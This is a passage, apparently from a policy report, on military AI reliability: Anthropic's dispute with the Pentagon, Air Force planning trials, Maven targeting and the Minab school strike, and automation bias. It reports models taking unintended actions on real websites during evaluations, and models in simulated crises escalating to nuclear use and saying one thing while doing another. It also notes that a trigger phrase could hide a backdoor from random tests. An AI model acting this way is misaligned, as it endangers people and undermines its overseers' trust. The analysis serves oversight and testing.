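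Better instructions are a weak remedy, since these instructions were false. A network that physically can't reach outside addresses protects outsiders whatever the model infers about its surroundings. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after finding further unintended actions on real websites, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

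### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce its terms by technical means.

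In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Reliability was a large part of Anthropic's case for limits on Claude's use, but not all of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake might be. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not a judgement on how the department ran its operations. Anthropic opposed surveillance partly over reliability, because it feared Claude might collect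 more about Americans than its user intended, and partly because it thought existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. It also told the court that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the department did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential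 to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement, he accepted that the department "makes military decisions" but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

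Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might degrade as the company introduced new data. He also cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its conduct in the press and an executive's questions about Claude's role in a military operation. Two days later, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

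The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no reasonable basis for expecting sabotage. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and that the government hadn't explained in its record why such tests would miss hidden biases or drift.

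The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. In April it declined to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority read the law as covering any manipulation that could deny a product's function, whatever the motive, according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, but it shaped Claude's behaviour in training, and the department could not keep using old versions "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deceptive subversion and did not reach a contractor's "honest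 and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law still stands, and by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers. Neither court decided whether Claude could reliably control a weapon.

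### Whether the supplier or the state should decide

The best argument for the supplier is that it knows the product. Anthropic trained Claude, tested it and saw it fail in ways that a buyer might take years to discover. If the maker of a jet engine sets a maximum temperature, an air force that runs the engine hotter ignores the best evidence it has. A supplier's warning matters even more when the buyer does little testing of its own. Kane and Chaudhry find that the department added seven suppliers without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration has also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds.

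An engine maker's limit is a number that engineers can check, but the California court's account of the negotiations includes no failure rate for Claude in an autonomous weapon and no threshold at which a better model would qualify. Anthropic also can't see the missions, and its blanket prohibition applies equally to a gun on a ship in open sea and one in a city.

The state knows where it will use the weapon, what the enemy is likely to do and what will happen if the weapon stays switched off. Unlike a software company, it also answers to voters and courts for the people it kills. A supplier with the final say over use also becomes a source of unpredictability. In a court declaration, Michael described a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. A crew with a missile two minutes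 away can't wait for a company's approval, and no test of the model would reveal that kind of delay. Amodei replies that Anthropic never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner", and Judge Lin found no evidence that it sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. Still, Thayer (2026) makes a fair point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's reserved control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

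The department's fear of hidden changes also has some technical basis. A supplier could in principle train a model to behave differently when it encounters a rare phrase, and random tests would probably miss this, just as they would miss the image software's trouble with an unusual load of pipes. But that is a reason to distrust every supplier's model, including those of the other companies, because signing an "any lawful use" clause doesn't make a model easier to inspect.

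The weakness in the department's position is that a use can be lawful even if the model is unreliable. The law of war sets no maximum failure rate, so "any lawful use" settles who may choose the use but not whether the model is reliable enough for it. Other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but that doesn't show that their models were reliable enough.

If the state is to decide whether to use a model for a given purpose, it needs the supplier's evidence. A contract could require the supplier to disclose known failures, with their rates and test conditions, and to deliver a model whose permitted uses do not depend on calling the supplier during an operation. The department would then test the model for that specific purpose. If it went ahead against the supplier's warning, it would record its reasons in writing for an independent tester to examine.

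The amount of testing needed depends on the use. For summaries, it may be enough to sample the model's work regularly and give readers a link to the original document, as long as they have time to open it. For an agent, the network should also enforce permissions that block access to systems outside its task. For a weapon, the department would need trials of the exact version of the model, in that weapon and in the conditions where it will be used. When the supplier releases a new version, the old one should stay in the weapon until the replacement has passed the same trials, even if that takes much longer than 30 days.

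## AI-written battle plans in Air Force trials and simulated crises

Officers can use planning software that makes mistakes if they have the time and knowledge to find them before anyone carries out the plan. In 2025 the US Air Force began comparing such software with its own planners, and in one trial the best tool's plans were workable about twice as often as the human planners'. But a workable plan can still be unwise, and the results were much more worrying when researchers let language models run simulated nuclear crises.

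### How software builds and ranks plans

A course of action is a plan that matches aircraft, weapons, timing and routes to a commander's aim. Suppose the aim is to stop an enemy radar from guiding missiles for an hour tomorrow morning. In one course of action, two bombers destroy the radar just before the hour begins. In another, an aircraft jams it for the whole hour.

*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how the Air Force's tools build battle plans. The software lists the possible actions against a target, such as bombing or jamming it. For each action, it ranks the aircraft and weapons that could carry it out. It then takes these pairings in order and adds whatever else each one needs, such as a tanker, a data link or a second aircraft to suppress air defences.

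Much of this is arithmetic that a person can verify. If a bomber needs 30 tonnes of fuel and carries 25, the plan fails without a tanker. The ranking is harder to verify because it depends on what the commander values. Suppose bombing has a 90% chance of silencing the radar and a 10% chance of costing an aircraft, while jamming has a 75% chance of success and a 2% chance of a loss. A simple program could score each plan as

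chance of success − w × chance of loss,

where w is how bad it would be to lose an aircraft, compared with how good it would be to silence the radar. Bombing comes out on top if w is below about 1.9, and jamming does if w is higher. Nobody can look up the right value of w. If a programmer chooses it without telling anyone, an officer can check every figure in the top plan and still not know why it came first.

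A bad measure of success can mislead a whole war effort. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* warns against purely mathematical models of war, citing the "body count" that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used in Vietnam.

### The DASH trials

The Air Force calls its trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies and a team of military programmers spend up to two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In the first trial, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle without the tools and then a similar one with them, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025).

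The tasks became harder over time. The second trial, which the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes, was about choosing the best weapon for a target. In the third, seven teams of programmers built tools to write whole courses of action, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, connected tools from different companies so that they could do all three tasks in sequence. The official accounts give these results:

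| Trial | Task | Speed with software | Quality of the software's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | List possible actions against a target | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on a par with people's |
| July 2025 | Choose the best weapon | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy on a par with people's; one tool 70% valid |
| September 2025 | Write whole courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% workable for the best tool, against 48% for people |
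| May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six jobs in the time of one | No figure |

Officials disagree about how much faster than people the software was in July 2025. Major General Robert Claude said that it produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from this that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, says it was 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The two officers may have been describing different tools or using different timing methods.

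These figures leave out the time it takes to check the plans. An officer who spent two minutes on each of the software's 10 plans would need 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three plans themselves. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 recommendations for about 20 problems in an hour. At the same rate, checking the roughly 300 recommendations for a single problem would take ten hours. In practice, officers will look at only the first few, so they are unlikely to see a good plan ranked 40th.

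The official statements about quality are also hard to reconcile. The Department of War puts the software's accuracy in July "on par with human performance" and says that one more fix would have raised the 70% tool above 90%. Claude said of the same trial that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, reports his example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Both accounts could be right if the people's plans were often unworkable too. More than half of the people's plans were unworkable in September, so human accuracy may be a low standard.

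Later trials haven't settled the matter. Ohlund said after the May 2026 trial that analysis was still under way (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). In a July 2026 trial, the rules of engagement changed during the battle, but the official account doesn't include the share of plans that were workable (Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*).

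### Why 97% may be too high

The 97% figure belongs to the best tool in the September trial, and picking the winner after a test exaggerates how good it is. Henley doesn't give the number of plans or the rules for judging them. If each of the seven teams' tools wrote 30 plans and was really right 90% of the time, there would be a 76% chance that at least one tool got 29 or more right, a score of about 97% or better. The Air Force could correct for this by testing the winning tool on new problems.

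Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the winner's developers had also helped it by putting all the briefing data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance for the software. In a war, somebody would have to do the same for new intelligence as it arrived.

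The organisers deliberately gave the human participants problems outside their normal training, about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand and an hour to solve everything. Most were trained in air operations but also had to deal with problems such as a drifting Navy ship and a strange electromagnetic signal. One was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% is therefore weak evidence of how an experienced staff would do on a familiar problem with its usual equipment. It may be a fair estimate for a staff that has to improvise, as can happen in war.

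The test was also easier than war because the simulation didn't fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Claude's example of a bad plan, two months earlier, had been about weather. A tool that scored 97% in September could still produce a plan that uses infrared weapons in cloud.

Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If software did all 13, got each one right 97% of the time and made its errors independently, only 67% of the plans would be free of errors. A later step might catch an earlier mistake or build on it. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

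### Language models in simulated crises

The AI systems in the DASH trials wrote plans after someone else had decided to fight. A commander or president might also ask a language model whether to fight at all, but a battle manager can't check that answer the way they can check whether a plan allows for enough fuel. Researchers have instead studied how models behave in crisis games.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested several language models in simulations. In each simulation, copies of the same model played all the countries and chose their moves from a fixed list. The models tended to escalate, entered arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons, according to the summary in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024).

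Making a model choose from a fixed list of options can hide how much its advice varies, so Shrivastava and colleagues let models answer freely. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked what the American president should do. In each simulation, a model answered the same prompt 20 times, and a program scored all 190 pairs of answers on a scale from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. When the researchers tested the scale on other texts, swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging the sentences gave 0.17 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They used 0.25 as the threshold for a difference in substance.

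All five models' answers varied by more than that. One GPT-4 answer advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops. Another advised spending $200 million to get automated defences to the fleet faster and letting sailors use flares and sound cannons against boats that threatened them. Both recommended going to the United Nations, but a navy would have to prepare differently for each.

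Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word. The researchers tested the four OpenAI models at this setting, using 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The answers varied much less than at the usual setting of 1, but still more than a difference in phrasing would explain. So two officers who ask the same question in different words may get different advice even at a temperature of zero.

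A commander who wants options might be glad to get 20 different plans, and the DASH organisers count variety as a benefit. Variety becomes a problem when an officer asks only once and doesn't know that asking again would have produced a different answer.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

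| Highest level reached, by share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Models chose all-out war less often than the last row suggests, because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one to represent an accident. This turned two of GPT-5.2's moves into all-out war. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The differences between models are weaker evidence than they look, because each model has only 14 results, including both sides of the game it played against itself. The gap between 86% and 64% is three results.

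The effect of a deadline is more convincing. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of six results and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight results and won six of its eight games against the other models. If the deadline made no difference and the results were independent, a split this lopsided would occur about three times in 1,000. Payne concedes that the deadline games also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change. But a tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called GPT-5.2 cautious, perhaps too cautious, and badly misjudged how it would act under a deadline.

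These percentages do not measure the chance that a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons. The models played leaders, not advisers, and no person could reject their choices. Their instructions described one leader as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play may have followed from the role. Every game also produced a winner, which may have made any concession look like defeat. The figures apply only to these three models, which their makers have since replaced.

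It's also hard to say how people would have played. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Shrivastava and colleagues, who include Lamparth, say only that the models had different tendencies and biases.

The games are still useful for finding things to test. If a deadline can drastically change a model's behavior in a game, a force should test whether the same happens to its planning tool when the prompt includes a warning that the enemy will attack in ten minutes.

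### Checking a plan in the time available

*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), disputes the usual argument for a lower standard, which is that people decide whether to use the plan. It argues that recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure and that the software has already narrowed the choices before a person sees them. The second point is difficult to answer, because an officer can't choose a better plan that the software never showed them.

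A force can measure the first problem. Let v be the share of the software's plans that are workable and c the share of faulty plans that officers catch. The share of all plans that are faulty and get past the officers is

(1 − v) × (1 − c).

If 97% of a tool's plans are free of faults and officers catch half of the faulty ones, 15 faulty plans in every 1,000 get through. If only 70% are free of faults, 30 in every 1,000 get through even when officers catch 90% of the faulty ones. A less accurate tool therefore needs much better checking, and accuracy makes up for weak checking only up to a point.

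The official accounts of the DASH trials give no figure for c, which is a serious gap. It probably falls when officers are short of time, faults are subtle or automation bias sets in. It also depends on what officers know. An officer familiar with the weapon and the forecast will see in seconds that cloud will block an infrared sensor, but one who isn't may never notice. The software is most attractive for unfamiliar problems, where its users are least able to check its plans. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, for example, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.

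Testers could estimate c by planting known faults in some plans and counting how many the officers find in the time they would have in a real operation. A separate, simple program could check fuel, range and weather first, so that people can look for the faults that need judgement. If a unit still misses too many faults, it needs a better tool, more time or somebody who knows the subject.

The answers should also be stable. Testers can give the tool the same situation many times and in different words, then compare the most important points, such as whether to shoot first. As with failures, 20 matching answers give 95% confidence only that the disagreement rate is below 14%. A tool can be consistently wrong, so the plan still needs checking. But if half the answers are to shoot and half are to wait, the officer should see that split, not just one answer.

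The tool should estimate the probability that each plan will work, and testers should compare these estimates with results. If it gives each of 100 plans a 90% chance of working and only 70 are workable, its estimates are too high. A written caution is not enough. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but on the same turn escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack.

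*AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asks forces to consider a system's scope, the quality of its data and how people interact with it. A force that has tested a tool on airstrikes shouldn't assume that the tool can also plan the rescue of a ship. The force should test the tool with the untidy data it will have in the field, not with spreadsheets the developers have corrected. CSET also recommends that units appoint an officer to record the software's flaws and its users' mistakes, much as they already report accidents. Those records would show whether officers catch as many faults in operations as they did in tests.

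Commanders should set in advance the minimum time needed to check a new plan. If an attack leaves them less time than that, they should choose from plans their staff have already checked.

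## The Maven targeting system in the 2026 war with Iran

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, a scale far beyond any planning trial. Maven is a decision-support system that uses AI to recommend targets, which people then approve. That same day, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Reports since then suggest that human approval is a weak safeguard when the reviewer sees the same mistaken data as the software.

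### From sensor to strike

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the commercial satellite company Maxar. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

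Image-recognition models detect some targets by searching live video from drones and satellites, and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Maven puts these detections on a map with other evidence, such as radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding Maven data from 179 sources in 2024. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it. The user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch the result. A language model, which was Anthropic's Claude when the war began, helps analysts find patterns in thousands of detections and suggests what to do next.

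Other targets come from the files that intelligence agencies keep on bases, headquarters and factories. For these targets, Maven's users start with a label that someone else chose, sometimes years earlier.

| Step | How an error can enter | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software labels a lorry as a missile launcher | An analyst who looks at the original image |
| Fusion of sources | Maven combines a new image with an old description | An officer who checks the date of each source |
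| Nomination | A building keeps its military label after civilians move in | An analyst who knows the site, or a specialist in civilian harm |
| Ranking | The software favours targets that are quick to hit over those that matter | A planner who knows the commander's aim |
| Human approval | The reviewer is rushed, or sees only the mistaken data | A second reviewer with separate evidence |
| Damage assessment | An analyst records a destroyed building as a success without asking who was inside | A separate team that looks for civilian casualties |

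Detection errors used to be common. According to figures first published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven made correct identifications about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The models have probably improved since.

Maven also removes some of the steps where people used to handle a target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says the work once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Each transfer took time and could introduce a copying mistake, but it also gave somebody a reason to look at the target again. Holland Michel warns in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ICRC study of decision-support systems, that merging many steps into one output can leave people with nothing to do except approve or reject it. An early error can then pass through every later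 step.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Much of the extra staff's work was drudgery. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it doesn't report how many of the small cell's targets were wrong. Without that count, mistakes per person could have risen 100-fold along with output.

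### The scale of Operation Epic Fury

The American campaign, called Operation Epic Fury, began at 1:15 a.m. on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reports. In May, Stanley gave a total of "13,000 targets in 38 days", according to Breaking Defense (2026). Two official counts fall in between: about 6,000 targets in U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and more than 11,000 in U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). Subtracting each count from the next gives the approximate pace:

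| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| Days 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

The first day therefore put by far the heaviest load on anyone checking targets. Maven's contribution to the pace is less clear. CSIS puts the pace at ten times what was possible before the system existed, while Kane and Chaudhry say it was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The number of aircraft and missiles within range must also have affected the pace.

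Descriptions of the first day also confuse the number of targets struck with the number Maven proposed. Caine counted targets struck, while Kane and Chaudhry, citing *The Washington Post*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. If Maven proposed 3,000 targets and people struck 1,000, the reviewers rejected two-thirds of them, but if it proposed 1,000 and people struck nearly all of them, the reviewers either had an excellent list or hardly reviewed it. The number of rejected nominations would therefore be one of the most useful figures the Pentagon could publish. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, but those statements don't show how many targets were already on file.

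A long campaign is also likely to make nominations worse, even if the software stays the same. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Once forces have destroyed eight of ten launchers hidden among thousands of vehicles, for example, the software raises about as many false alarms as before but has only two real launchers left to find. Reviewers who had learned to trust the software in the first week would need to be more suspicious of it by the fifth.

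### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some other counts exceed 170. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that in September the mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The mission also said that American forces had acted recklessly beforehand, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

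The American military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site, an official told the Associated Press (2026), but four months later the administration still had not directly accepted blame. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

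Old data is the best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike, although most of the evidence comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the early inquiry pointed to an American strike and probably to an intelligence error about the target. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* summarises reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records wrongly labelled the school as a military objective. The New York Times (2026) explained that officers should check such records, when they are old, against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It added that Iran's navy was a top priority for President Trump in the war but had not historically been one for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Files on naval sites may therefore have been older than most.

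The information needed to correct the file existed. Public sources showed a school on the base, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but the targeting staff missed it, partly because the military's systems did not share data. (That account comes from the *Los Angeles Times*, as relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.)

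The evidence about AI's role is more limited. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. According to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation, Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

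Semafor's sources blame people and old data instead of AI, and an article in Lawfare puts the responsibility on the Pentagon. Each account could be right about part of what happened if people failed to update a record, the software turned the record into a recommendation, and other people trusted it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person may not have had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

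It isn't publicly known who approved the target, how long they looked at it or what Maven showed them. It also isn't known whether an image-recognition model was ever run on images of the building, or whether Claude processed its file. The New York Times reported that investigators considered whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It is also unclear how many of the day's other targets came from equally old records. If hundreds did, other strikes may have been mistakes too.

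Ordinary tests, in which testers give Maven correct records and check whether it ranks them sensibly, would not have found this fault. A reliability requirement should therefore include the age of the data among the operating conditions, along with the weather and enemy deception. For example, a force might decide that Maven may recommend a building as a target only if someone has checked its record against an image from the past month.

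### How much review a thousand targets need

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate, so mistakes will follow. The severity of the problem depends on how many target nominations are wrong and how good the review is.

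The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates for Maven. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets in a day.

| Wrong nominations | Wrong strikes if reviewers catch 90% | Share reviewers must catch to let only one through |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 targets) | 1 | 90% |
| 5% (50 targets) | 5 | 98% |
| 10% (100 targets) | 10 | 99% |

At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 hours. Finishing them in a day would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts, with seven on duty at any time. This would occupy an entire targeting cell of the size the Army used in its exercises.

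Even at an hour per target, checking would need only about 125 people working eight-hour shifts, which is a small number for a campaign with more than 11,000 combat flights in its first 29 days. When a commander says there was no time to check, it usually means that nobody had assigned the people. Some targets, such as a mobile launcher that is about to fire, allow only minutes. But buildings don't move, and the United States chose the date the war began, so its staff could have checked most buildings on the first day's list in the weeks before.

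More time won't help, however, if reviewers spend it on the wrong evidence. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, 30 because the software misread an image and 20 because a record is out of date. Reviewers who study the images carefully but trust the records might catch 27 of the misread images and none of the outdated records, letting 23 wrong targets through. If they also had a recent image of every site and used it to catch 16 of the outdated records, only seven would get through. Semafor makes the same point about Minab, saying that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current and older images.

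### Automation bias

Reviewers who have the right evidence may still accept a wrong recommendation because of automation bias. The ICRC warns that this is especially likely when the output fits what the user already expects. For example, an officer who has been told that a district is full of enemy bases will find it plausible that there is another one there.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested two forms of automation bias by having students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right and others without one. When the aid failed to report a problem that the instruments showed, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the instruments contradicted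 it and the students had learned that the instruments were always right. This suggests that targeting software can make people worse at noticing what it leaves out, such as a school.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied who is most prone to automation bias. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and the adviser's stated competence.

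That pattern is a problem for Maven because its user base is growing quickly. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000. Many of them must be fairly new to it, and a short course could move them from too much suspicion to too much trust. Longer training may prevent this if it includes many of the software's real mistakes, so that users learn to recognize them.

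*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) used a task closer to the decision to kill. Participants saw ambiguous images, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer about 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another, which made their decisions much less accurate.

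None of these participants was a targeting officer, and none was making decisions that could kill anyone. Professionals might resist bad advice better because they know the subject and would have to answer for a mistake, or worse because they are tired, their commander wants the list finished and the software has been right all week. The experiments are good evidence that the bias exists, but the Pentagon would have to test its own staff to learn how often Maven's reviewers miss errors.

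### Israel's Lavender

Reported figures do exist for Lavender, the Israeli system that ranks individuals for possible attack. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, cites Israeli intelligence officers who said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 10% of them wrong. At that rate, up to 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake.

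According to one officer, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They assumed that a woman on the list was an error, since the armed groups had no female fighters. At that speed, one reviewer could review 1,000 names in under six hours. But the check would not catch the most likely mistake, which was a man whom Lavender had marked wrongly.

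The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two sides disagree mainly about what happened after a person was listed and before the strike. Records of how long analysts took and how many names they removed could settle much of this disagreement. Neither figure can be used as an estimate for Maven, because Lavender marked people and Maven proposed sites.

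### Whether AI could spare civilians

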